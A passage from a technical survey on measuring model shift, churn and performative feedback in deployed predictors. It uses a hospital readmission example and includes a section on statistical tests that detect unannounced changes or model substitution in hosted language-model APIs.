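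which is the sum of the squared changes in all parameters. For the hospital it is 0.98², or 0.96. The figure depends on how the hospital records frailty. If the code were 1 for patients who are not frail, both parameters would change and Δ would be 1.92. If frailty were a score of 0 or 100, Δ would be about 0.0001. The predictions are the same in all three cases.

Parameters can also change without affecting any prediction. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each record frailty and always agree. One version of the model puts the whole weight of 1.79 on the nurse's record, and the next puts it on the doctor's. Δ is 6.4, far more than for the real retraining, yet every patient's predicted risk is unchanged. Neural networks allow many such changes, because swapping two internal units along with their connections leaves the output the same.

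Disagreement is the probability that two versions M and M′ make different decisions about a randomly chosen case:

P( M(x) ≠ M′(x) )

Much of the literature calls this churn. Under the hospital's 30% rule, the old version flags the 200 frail patients and the retrained version flags nobody, so disagreement is 20%. Disagreement would be zero if the threshold were 50%, because neither version would flag anyone, or if retraining had lowered the frail patients' predicted risk only to 35%, because both versions would flag them under the 30% rule. Because predicted probabilities can change without changing any decision, Altmeyer and colleagues prefer a measure that uses the probabilities.

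### MMD on predicted probabilities

That measure applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to predicted probabilities instead of records, comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same cases. Altmeyer and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel with a length-scale of 0.5, so k(p, p′) = exp(−2(p − p′)²) for probabilities p and p′. With this kernel, the hospital's retraining gives about 0.006, and a fall to 35% would give 0.0004. Altmeyer and colleagues compute the measure both on cases from the data and on a grid of points that covers the range of every feature. The grid includes kinds of cases that the data lack, but with ten values for each of 11 features it would have 100 billion points.

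Contrary to what Altmeyer and colleagues state, this measure can be zero when the two classifiers differ, because MMD compares two collections of probabilities without tracking which patient each one belongs to. Suppose a hospital has 500 medical and 500 surgical patients. The old version gives medical patients a risk of 40% and surgical patients 10%, and the new version does the reverse. Both versions assign 40% to 500 patients and 10% to the other 500, so the two distributions are identical and the MMD between them is zero, but under the 30% rule the versions disagree about all 1,000 patients.

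Comparing the two predictions for each patient avoids the problem. The average absolute change in predicted risk is 30 percentage points in the swap and 4 points in the hospital's retraining. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, propose another paired measure, called surrogate churn:

½ · E‖ (f₁(x) / max f₁(x))^α − (f₂(x) / max f₂(x))^α ‖₁

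Here f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two versions' lists of probabilities for all classes, and the analyst divides each list by its largest entry. As α grows, the measure approaches ordinary churn, with each version's most probable class taken as its decision. For the hospital's retraining, the measure is 4.2% at α = 1, but ordinary churn in the most probable class is zero because both versions put every patient's risk below 50%.

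### Decisiveness and test scores

Decisiveness is the mean squared distance of the predicted probability from 0.5:

(1/N) · Σᵢ (σ(M(xᵢ)) − 0.5)²

In this formula M(x) is the model's output on the log-odds scale, and the sigmoid function σ converts it into a probability. The measure runs from 0, when every prediction is 50%, to 0.25, when every prediction is 0% or 100%. At the hospital it rises from

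0.2 × (0.4 − 0.5)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.130

to

0.2 × (0.2 − 0.5)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.146.

Altmeyer and colleagues interpret a change in decisiveness as a sign that the boundary between the two classes has moved. But a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is as decisive as one that gives everyone 90%. Decisiveness is also measured from 0.5, which has little meaning for a hospital that acts at 30%. If it is measured from 0.3 instead, it is 0.034 for both versions, even though the earlier version flags every frail patient and the later version flags none of them.

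The last measure is the change in a test score, which can differ depending on the score used. Altmeyer and colleagues use the F-score (F1) on test records that they leave untouched throughout. Suppose the hospital sets aside 1,000 records from before follow-up and treats flags as forecasts of readmission. The old version makes 200 errors on them, 120 false alarms and 80 missed readmissions. The retrained version raises no false alarms but misses all 160 readmissions, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. The F-score falls from 0.44 to zero because the retrained version identifies no readmissions. The AUC stays at 0.68 because both versions rank frail patients above the others.

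Test scores also don't show how many individual decisions have changed. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They disagree on 1% of cases if the better one corrects a few errors and changes nothing else, but on 19% if they never make an error on the same case. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that this disagreement, called churn, can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, here 10% + 9%.

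The table compares four pairs of versions under the 30% rule. Accuracy refers to records from before follow-up, and the figure for the swap assumes that both groups have an actual risk of 25%.

| Change between versions | Parameter distance Δ | Disagreement | MMD² on probabilities | Change in decisiveness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients' risk falls from 40% to 20% | 0.96 | 20% | 0.006 | +0.016 | +4 points |
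| Frail patients' risk falls from 40% to 35% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0004 | +0.0025 | 0 |
| Weight moves to a duplicate record | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal groups swap 40% and 10% | 16 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How much a model changes when nothing else does

To interpret a disagreement of 20% between two versions, an analyst needs to know how much versions differ when the population has not changed. One source of such differences is chance in training. A neural network usually starts from random weights and processes its training records in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Accuracy was about 91.7% each time, but two runs disagreed on about 8% of test images. Starting from the same weights reduced this disagreement, or churn, to 5.7%, while fixing only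 the order of records made almost no difference. With both fixed, churn was zero on ordinary processors but still 3.7% on graphics processors, whose calculations are not exactly repeatable.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models of similar accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same case. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures it by counting the cases that receive conflicting predictions from models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a baseline model's.

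Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied multiplicity in medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. They trained 1,500 networks, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer within each combination. The differences in accuracy within a combination were almost never statistically significant, but the share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

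Lockfisch and colleagues also use a theoretical result to estimate roughly how much churn to expect. If a group of independently trained models is well calibrated, meaning that the share of models voting for a class matches how often that class is correct, two of them disagree about as often as a single model is wrong. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this well, with an error rate of 8.3% and churn of 8.0%.

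Varying only the seed can understate the noise, because real retraining usually involves new records. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, estimated the effect of new training samples on nine chemistry datasets with between 304 and 4,658 training records. They imitated new samples with the bootstrap, which draws records at random from the original sample, with replacement, until the new sample is the same size. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, each on a different bootstrap sample, and compared all 45 pairs. Depending on the dataset, accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but the networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test predictions.

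Averaging five networks trained on different bootstrap samples reduced this churn by 40% to 54%, while averaging five trained on the same sample did not consistently reduce it. This suggests that much of the churn came from the choice of records. Prastalo and Jablonka note a precedent in medicine, where Riley and Collins refitted clinical prediction models on 1,000 bootstrap samples and found that individual patients' predicted risks varied considerably.

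The random seed makes no difference to the hospital's logistic regression, which has a single best fit to any set of records. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), two models trained on the same data can differ when training is random and the class of models is not convex, because training can then end at different solutions. The regression's estimates still vary with new records. If frail patients' true risk stays at 40%, the estimate from 200 of them has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The difference between two months' estimates then has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so a fall of 20 points is about four times the usual noise. The estimate would drop below the 30% threshold by chance only about once in 600 retrainings, so the baseline for disagreement is practically zero.

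With a threshold of 40%, the baseline would be very different, because about half of all retrainings would flag the frail patients. If a random retraining flags a patient with probability q, two retrainings disagree about that patient with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of the yes-or-no decision. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) also uses this link between disagreement and variance. With q at one half, two retrainings would disagree about the frail patients half the time, and a disagreement of 20% of all patients would be routine. Churn therefore depends heavily on how many cases lie close to the threshold.

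Decisiveness is noisier at this hospital because the 800 other patients dominate the average, and small errors in their estimated risk move it. Between two retrainings on fresh months from an unchanged population, the difference in decisiveness has a standard deviation of about 0.010, so the observed rise of 0.016 is hard to distinguish from noise. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that retraining alone inflates decisiveness to some degree. In their simulations of recourse, the first and last classifiers disagreed on up to nearly 25% of individuals. That figure also needs to be compared with the disagreement that retraining produces when the population is unchanged.

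### Tests for unannounced changes in hosted language models

Most users reach large language models through an API and cannot inspect them. The provider may update the model, compress it to save money or add hidden instructions without telling users. Organizations that build systems on such models can still measure churn in the systems' behavior, which *RADE* (2026) defines as the probability that two consecutive versions handle the same request differently, for example when one answers it and the other refuses or passes it to a person. This measure shows which requests need inspection, but it doesn't count changes in what the answer says when both versions answer.

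Testing the text itself is harder because a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so even an unchanged model normally gives varying answers to the same prompt. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two samples of answers using MMD. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It compares only answers to the same prompt, so an exchange of answers between prompts cannot cancel out the way the exchange of risks between medical and surgical patients did. However, the kernel ignores how tokens combine, so the test cannot distinguish a model that writes "red apple" or "green pear" equally often from one that writes "red pear" or "green apple" equally often.

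This test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models differed, according to the test, from the versions Meta had released.

Detecting smaller changes requires more information from each answer. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process several users' requests together. They therefore average ten samples from each period, take the mean absolute difference between the two averages across tokens,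 and run a permutation test.

The evaluation covered 290 altered versions of five open models, some with only a single step of additional training. The test's AUC, here the chance that its statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues with ten answers per prompt. Changes made by LoRA, a kind of additional training that uses fewer computing resources and adjusts a small set of extra weights, were harder to detect, and parameter distance helps explain why. One ordinary training step moved a small model's parameters about as far as 256 LoRA steps did. Parameter distance is informative in this comparison because both altered models started from the same parameters.

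The researchers then monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the minimum randomness setting, a model normally returns the same token every time, but on these prompts the answer varies, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

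The method works as follows:

1. Send many short prompts three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Sample each chosen prompt 50 times to obtain a reference distribution.
3. At each later check, send five of these prompts three times each.
4. For each prompt, compute the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in token shares) between new and reference answers, and average the results.

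With these 15 requests, the method detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, and changes from a single training step with an AUC of 0.87. At the same cost, Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to minimum randomness, reached 0.61. In daily checks of 53 services over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different, larger one.

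Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, address a cruder change. Relay services resell access to many models, and a dishonest one may substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer has paid for. The test has five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a colour. It compares 50 answers to each prompt with 1,000 reference answers from a trusted source, using a chi-squared test, and combines the five p-values:

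T = (1/5) · Σⱼ tan( π(½ − pⱼ) )

p_combined = ½ − arctan(T) / π

A small p-value becomes a very large term, so one prompt that reveals a change is enough to make the combined p-value small. If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. For four of these, they varied the number of requests used to check whether a provider was serving the model it claimed. With 250 requests, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the case where the provider served the claimed model and the cases where it served one of 15 substitutes. An audit cost less than five cents. This success rate can't be compared with the AUC figures above, because replacing a whole model is a much larger change than one step of training.

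### Why a detected change does not reveal its cause

The audits also often rejected the claimed model when Miao and colleagues altered only its settings or instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under large alterations, such as an instruction to always choose the first option. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed up to 31% of audits under minor alterations. Additional training, compression, a new system prompt and different server hardware can all change a model's output distribution, and log-probability tracking does not show which of them caused a change. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

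Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, note that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether the change was intentional. They also found that the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effects. Across seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models, average deviation from a trusted reference had little detectable association with accuracy on difficult science questions. However, where the deviation was extreme in some runs, pass rates on a test of long computer tasks declined as the models' exposure to the tasks increased.

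An owner with the training code and records can investigate further than an outside tester. The hospital could run its old code on the new records and its new code on the old records. If only the new records lower frail patients' predicted risk to 20%, the data caused the model shift, not a change in software. But follow-up and the drug that halves frail patients' risk produce identical records, so every measure of model shift would be the same for both.

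## Theory: what the records of a deployed system can identify

Follow-up and the new drug produce identical hospital records, so neither a more sensitive measure nor a larger sample would help distinguish them. The hospital needs a different kind of data. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it exactly, given stated assumptions. Performative prediction, the theory of models that influence their own data, can be used to work out when a feedback effect is identified.

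### The distribution map and its sensitivity

Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its performance on the data that its own use produces. With ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on one record z and D(θ) for the distribution map, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters affect both the loss and the data, so there are two ways to lower this risk. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls them learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means changing the data to make them easier to predict.

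The basic theory assumes that the map from the deployed model to the data distribution stays fixed over time. Under this assumption, deploying the same model in March and in October produces the same distribution, so every data shift is endogenous, meaning that it results from a change in the deployed model.

Sensitivity limits how strongly the data can respond to the model. A map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

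W( D(θ), D(θ′) ) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

where W is the Wasserstein distance. If ε is zero, the model has no effect on the data.

The hospital's 30% rule violates this condition for every ε. If the predicted risk for frail patients falls from 30% to 29.9%, they lose their flags and their actual risk jumps from 20% to 40%. Suppose instead the nurses match their effort to the prediction, so that a frail patient with predicted risk p has an actual risk of 40% − p/2. A prediction of 40% still lowers the risk to 20%, but a small change in the prediction now has a small effect. Among frail patients, the Wasserstein distance between the outcome distributions under two predictions is half the difference between the predictions, so ε = 0.5.

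### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues model retraining as a sequence in which each model is the best fit to the data that the previous one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A performatively stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged. Their main theorem requires the loss to be β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the record. The loss must also be γ-strongly convex, meaning roughly that it curves upward at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ_PS, and retraining approaches it at a steady rate:

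‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ · ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance of 1 apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the gradients of the average loss differ by at most εβ. Because the loss is strongly convex, the two retrained models are at most εβ/γ apart. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together.

With the loss ½(y − p)², both β and γ are 1, so the nurses' proportional effort gives a ratio of 0.5. Starting from 40%, the predicted risk for frail patients goes to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and it settles at 26.7%. Its distance from that final value halves each time. If the nurses were twice as effective, so that the actual risk was 40% − p, the ratio would be 1. A model that started at 30% would then alternate between 30% and 10% forever.

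Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one example, the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss is smooth and convex but not strongly convex. From any starting point except zero, retraining ends up alternating between 1 and −1, however small ε is. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a missing condition only removes the guarantee, so retraining may still converge in a particular case.

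Under the 30% rule, retraining does not converge. The first retraining removes the flags, and the next one restores them because frail patients' risk has returned to 40%. Readmissions alternate between 120 and 160 a month, and no stable model exists. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier work on convergence relies on the sensitivity condition, and retraining can quickly become unstable when the distribution map is not continuous. A threshold is less destabilizing if patients' predicted risks are spread out, because a small change in the model then moves only a few patients across it.

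### Zero shift at a stable model

Suppose the hospital with proportional effort has reached its stable model. Frail patients have a predicted risk of 26.7%, and 26.7% of them return. Apart from sampling noise, each month's records match the previous month's, so every measure of month-to-month data shift is zero. Retraining returns the same model, so model shift is zero too.

The feedback effect has not diminished. The nurses' follow-up still prevents about 27 of the 80 readmissions that frail patients would otherwise have each month. Comparison with a fixed reference window from before deployment would show the fall in their readmission rate from 40% to 26.7%, but an outside cause could have produced the same fall.

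Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it. Anyone with the records can check stability by retraining the model on them and seeing whether it changes. Retraining cannot show whether the model is performatively optimal, meaning it has the lowest performative risk of all models, because that depends on data that other models would have produced.

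Stable and optimal models generally differ. With squared error, the hospital's optimal prediction for frail patients is 32.5%, although their actual risk under that prediction is 23.75%. Overstating the risk increases the nurses' effort, which makes readmission rarer and easier to predict. The average squared error for frail patients is therefore 0.189, compared with 0.196 under the stable model. Steering the outcome happens to help patients here, but a prediction that made a bad outcome more certain would reduce the error in the same way.

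Perdomo and colleagues give such a self-fulfilling example with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, then for X = 1 the stable model correctly predicts 75%, while the optimal model predicts 83% and the actual probability becomes 77%. In general, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the record. For the hospital this bound is 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

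### Feedback mixed with outside change

Lee and Zrnic's mixture, Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ, lets the outside distribution Pₜ vary from month to month, so the stable model changes over time. Suppose a quarter of the hospital's frail patients are in wards where nobody looks at the predictions. If these patients' risk is 40%, the stable prediction for all frail patients is 29.1%. If an outside change lowers their risk to 20%, the stable prediction falls to 25.5%.

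Outside data also dampen the feedback, because each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. In the example where the nurses' effectiveness made retraining alternate endlessly, αₜ = 0.25 would lower this factor from 1 to 0.75, and retraining would converge. Lee and Zrnic measure success by stability regret, the total extra loss compared with a sequence of models, each stable for its own period. Their bound on this regret for repeated retraining grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

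They tested this on a credit dataset of 30,000 people, with simulated applicants who adjust some of their features in response to the model. Regret was lower when the weight of the outside distribution shrank quickly, if that distribution changed at random each round. If it stayed constant, regret was lowest when all the data came from it. An outside component can therefore make retraining easier or harder, depending on how much it changes.

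Lee and Zrnic treat αₜ and Pₜ as given, and one stream of records cannot reveal them. Let Oₜ be the distribution that the hospital observes in month t. Setting αₜ = 1 and Pₜ = Oₜ in every month reproduces any stream exactly, without any feedback. Many other explanations fit equally well. For any weight αₜ above zero, choose any map for which (1 − αₜ) D(θₜ) never exceeds Oₜ, and solve for the outside distribution:

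Pₜ = ( Oₜ − (1 − αₜ) D(θₜ) ) / αₜ

The result has no negative probabilities and adds up to 1, so it is a valid distribution. At the original hospital, where the risk of frail patients fell from 40% to 20%, all of these explanations fit the months with the model:

| Outside weight αₜ | Frail patients' risk where staff use the model | Frail patients' risk in the outside component | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
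| 0 | 20% | – | 20% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | – | 20% | 20% |

In the row with 40%, follow-up has no effect. In the row with 10%, it is more effective than the hospital believes.

Records can sometimes rule out the opposite extreme, in which feedback explains everything. If the hospital deploys the same model in two different months and the data differ by more than chance would explain, a fixed distribution map cannot account for the difference, so something outside must have changed. This reasoning fails if the model's effects build up over time, as when patients gradually lose trust in the nurses' calls. A single stream cannot show that feedback is present without an assumption about the outside distribution. If the hospital knew which wards ignored the predictions, and their patients were otherwise comparable, it could observe Pₜ directly.

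### Two worlds with the same records

The hospital example reduces the problem to two possible worlds. In both, the nurses start to follow up flagged patients in the same month, and the patients' risk halves. In the follow-up world, the follow-up causes the drop. In the drug world, the follow-up has no effect, and the drop is caused by the new drug, which arrives that month.

| Readmissions per month | Follow-up world | Drug world |
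|---|---|---|
| Frail patients before the model | 80 | 80 |
| Frail patients with the model | 40 | 40 |
| Frail patients after flagging stops | 80 | 40 |
| All patients after flagging stops | 160 | 120 |

As long as flagging continues, the records are the same in both worlds, which limits any test for feedback. Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The drug world has no feedback, so the test gives a positive result there at most 5% of the time. Because the records are the same, it gives a positive result equally rarely in the follow-up world, where the feedback is real, even with ten more years of records.

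Recording the flags does not help either, because in both worlds all frail patients have flags and nobody else does. Records of who took the drug could help if some frail patients did not take it, but then the analyst would need a causal argument about why those patients went without it.

When flagging stops, frail patients' risk returns to 40% in the follow-up world and stays at 20% in the drug world. With 200 frail patients a month, the expected number of readmissions is 80 in the follow-up world and 40 in the drug world, with standard deviations of about 7 and 6. So if nothing else changed, one month without flagging would almost certainly show which world is the real one. In the follow-up world, that month would also lead to an expected 40 additional readmissions.

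Retraining under the 30% rule would stop the flags and so create an unplanned test. In the drug world, the retrained model would stay at 20% permanently, while in the follow-up world the flags and the risk would begin to alternate. An outside influence that rose and fell in step with the flags would still fit those records. To rule it out, the analyst must assume that outside changes do not follow the deployment schedule. That assumption is doubtful when the schedule depends on the data, as it does with retraining, and much safer when flags are assigned at random.

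### What a new model would do

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study feedback that changes outcomes but not inputs. The inputs X determine the prediction Ŷ, and both can affect the outcome Y. They want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[ Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ) ]

where "do" means that someone sets the prediction to ŷ whatever the model would have predicted. If the hospital's prediction is simply a flag, M(frail, flag) is 20% in both worlds. M(frail, no flag) is 40% in the follow-up world and 20% in the drug world, and the months with the model contain no unflagged frail patients.

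An owner who ignores feedback and fits outcomes to inputs alone will make errors as soon as the deployed model changes. Suppose the outcome is a function of the inputs plus κŶ plus noise. Here κ is the strength of the feedback (the paper calls it α, which already stands for the outside weight above). Let d² be the average squared difference between the predictions of the old and the new deployed model. If the owner has the best possible fit to records from the old model, its extra loss under the new one lies between two limits:

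½ · c_min · κ² · d² ≤ extra loss ≤ ½ · c_max · κ² · d²

where c_min and c_max are the least and greatest curvature of the loss. For squared error both are 2, so the extra loss is exactly κ²d².

At the hospital with proportional effort, κ is −0.5. If a model that predicts 40% for frail patients is replaced by one that predicts 20%, d² is 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. These patients' risk is 20% in the old records but 30% under the new model. Relying on the old records therefore gives a squared error, averaged over all patients, of κ²d² = 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002. Anyone with both models and a list of patients can compute d², which is a measure of model shift. But the same d² would produce no such error if κ were zero, and comparing the two models does not reveal κ.

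Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions restricting how outcomes arise, the records cannot identify M when the deployed model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. Each set of inputs then occurs with only one prediction, which violates positivity, so a function that uses only the inputs can fit the records as well as the true M.

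They demonstrated the problem with US Census income data, to which they added an artificial feedback effect of known strength. They fitted a second model that used the logged prediction as an additional input, and then changed the deployed model. With 200,000 training records and a deterministic linear model, this second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected this. After the change, its error was high regardless of the strength of the feedback, and higher than that of a model without the logged prediction.

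### Three conditions that restore identification

Randomized predictions solve the problem with the fewest assumptions. If chance gives similar patients different predictions, the analyst can compare their outcomes directly. The records then identify the effect of any new model that, for each kind of case, makes only predictions the old model had some chance of making. Some organizations may already add noise to their predictions for another reason, such as protecting privacy. Randomness in the decision also works if the prediction affects the outcome only through that decision. In the Census experiments, a small amount of noise was enough with 200,000 records. Noise with a limited range supports conclusions only about models whose predictions are close to the old model's. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that random predictions in lending would mean random interest rates, which regulation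 prevents.

Records from a deterministic model can be enough to identify the effect of its predictions if the model is more complex than the process it predicts, a condition called overparameterization. Suppose the outcome depends on one input x and the prediction ŷ through the formula ax + bŷ, and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x². The records then follow the curve ax + bx². If the direct effect of x is a straight line, all the curvature must come from the prediction, and the analyst can read off b. The general result requires three things: the effects of the inputs and the prediction add up, the effect of the prediction is linear, and no function in the class assumed for the direct effect is proportional to the deployed model. The result is only as reliable as the choice of that class. If the direct effect of x is actually curved, the analyst will mistake the curvature for feedback and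 cannot detect the error from the same records.

A discrete prediction, such as a flag, changes abruptly at a threshold, and this can reveal its effect. Suppose the hospital scores frailty from 0 to 100 on a continuous scale and flags everyone above 80. If risk without follow-up rises smoothly with the score, a sudden drop in observed risk at 80 shows the effect of the flag. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. To extend the result to patients far from the threshold, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the effects of score and flag add up, so that a flag changes everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points. If follow-up instead halves each patient's risk, this assumption fails, and the records identify the effect only near the threshold. If doctors also prescribed the new drug to everyone above 80, the records could not separate the drug's effect from the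 flag's even there.

The hospital's records meet none of these conditions. Its flags are not random, its yes-or-no feature cannot support a more complex model, and no patients lie just above or below a threshold. The hospital could add randomness to its flags or measure frailty more finely, but it cannot recover the missing comparisons from the months of records it already has.

All three results also assume that the model leaves the mix of inputs unchanged and that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome. The second assumption can fail even at a hospital that flags patients at random. If the nurses have a fixed number of hours, flagging more patients means less time for each, so the effect of flagging one more patient can't simply be scaled up to predict the effect of a model that flags twice as many. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing models in small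 steps, because conclusions about models very different from the current one depend more heavily on the assumptions.

Other recent work agrees that observational records are rarely enough to identify feedback. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) notes that causal models of feedback typically need strong assumptions for identification. Its own guarantees require only that the data respond smoothly to the model, but they concern how well a model will predict, not why the data changed. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) argues that testing for feedback requires intervening on the predictions, because predictions depend on the inputs and comparing outcomes across them is therefore not a valid test.

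### Why operators need to log predictions

Randomizing flags helps identify their effect only if the records show which patients were flagged. Suppose the follow-up world's hospital withholds flags from a random half of its 200 frail patients. Of the 100 with flags, 20 return, and of the 100 without, 40 return. If the records contain only frailty and readmission, they show 60 returns among 200 frail patients, a risk of 30%. A hospital where follow-up does nothing and every frail patient has a 30% risk would have the same records. Recording the flag as well would distinguish the two hospitals.

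The operator of a deterministic model could in principle recompute old predictions from the saved inputs if it kept every version of the model. Recomputing them is impossible if they included random noise that nobody saved. Recomputed predictions also don't show what staff saw and did when they could override a flag, so the log should include the decision too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that benchmark datasets rarely contain the deployed model's predictions, which makes it hard for researchers to study feedback with these datasets.

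### Statistical inference with feedback

Identification results assume unlimited data, but a hospital has only a few hundred frail patients a month and needs to know how uncertain its estimates are. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proved the first central limit theorem for repeated retraining in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to cover gradual updates as well as full retraining, in a longer paper with the same main title.

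The difficulty is that errors carry over. A chance error in this month's model changes next month's data, which in turn changes the next model. Let G(θ) be the model that an owner would obtain by retraining on unlimited data from D(θ), and let ∇G be its derivative, which measures how far the retrained model moves when the deployed one moves slightly. With n records per round, the error of the model in round t is approximately normal with variance Vₜ/n, where

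Vₜ₊₁ = ∇G · Vₜ · ∇Gᵀ + Σₜ

The term Σₜ is the sampling variance from the current round, and the other term is the uncertainty carried over from earlier rounds. Without feedback, ∇G is zero, so no uncertainty carries over.

For the hospital with proportional effort, ∇G is −0.5. Near the stable model, the current round's 200 frail patients give a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. Errors inherited from earlier rounds increase the variance by a third in the long run, so the correct standard error is 3.6 points.

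These results are also sharper than the earlier theory. For n records with m variables each, the error bound of Perdomo and colleagues shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/m), while the new intervals shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2). With ten variables, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many records under the old bound and four times as many with the new intervals. Li and colleagues also narrow the intervals by combining a few known outcomes with machine predictions for many cases whose outcomes are unknown.

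Gao, Wen and colleagues tested nominal 95% intervals in four settings, with 10,000 repetitions each. Two settings simulate a lender whose interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. Another uses data on students, in which those with lower predicted success are more likely to receive support. In the last, a router chooses between a fast and a slow mode of a small language model for each of five attempts at a question, and the mode that gave the best answer becomes the label for training the next router. The table shows how often the intervals contained the stable model:

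| Setting | Size of ∇G | Interval from the first retraining only | Repeated retraining, current error only | Repeated retraining, inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, mild feedback | 0.008 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Student support | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model router | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

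The intervals from the first retraining contained their own target, the model that unlimited data from the first deployment would give, about 95% of the time. The stable model, which retraining eventually settles on, was different from that target. Under strong feedback, the intervals therefore contained the stable model less than 5% of the time, even though they looked ordinary. The inherited error made a clear difference only under strong feedback.

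An estimate of ∇G provides incomplete evidence of feedback. In the lending simulation with mild feedback, the model changed the mix of borrowers, but this change had almost no effect on the next fitted model, so ∇G was close to zero. A near-zero value therefore shows that feedback barely affects retraining, but not whether it affects people.

Ordinary retraining records are not enough to compute this estimate. In both papers, the estimate comes from deploying slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter, and collecting additional records under each. As a practical example, Li and colleagues suggest setting slightly different prices in different local markets. Gao, Wen and colleagues had written the rule by which predictions influenced random choices in the student and router settings, so they used that exact rule instead. The router, for example, gave each mode at least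 a 10% chance on every attempt, so positivity held by design.

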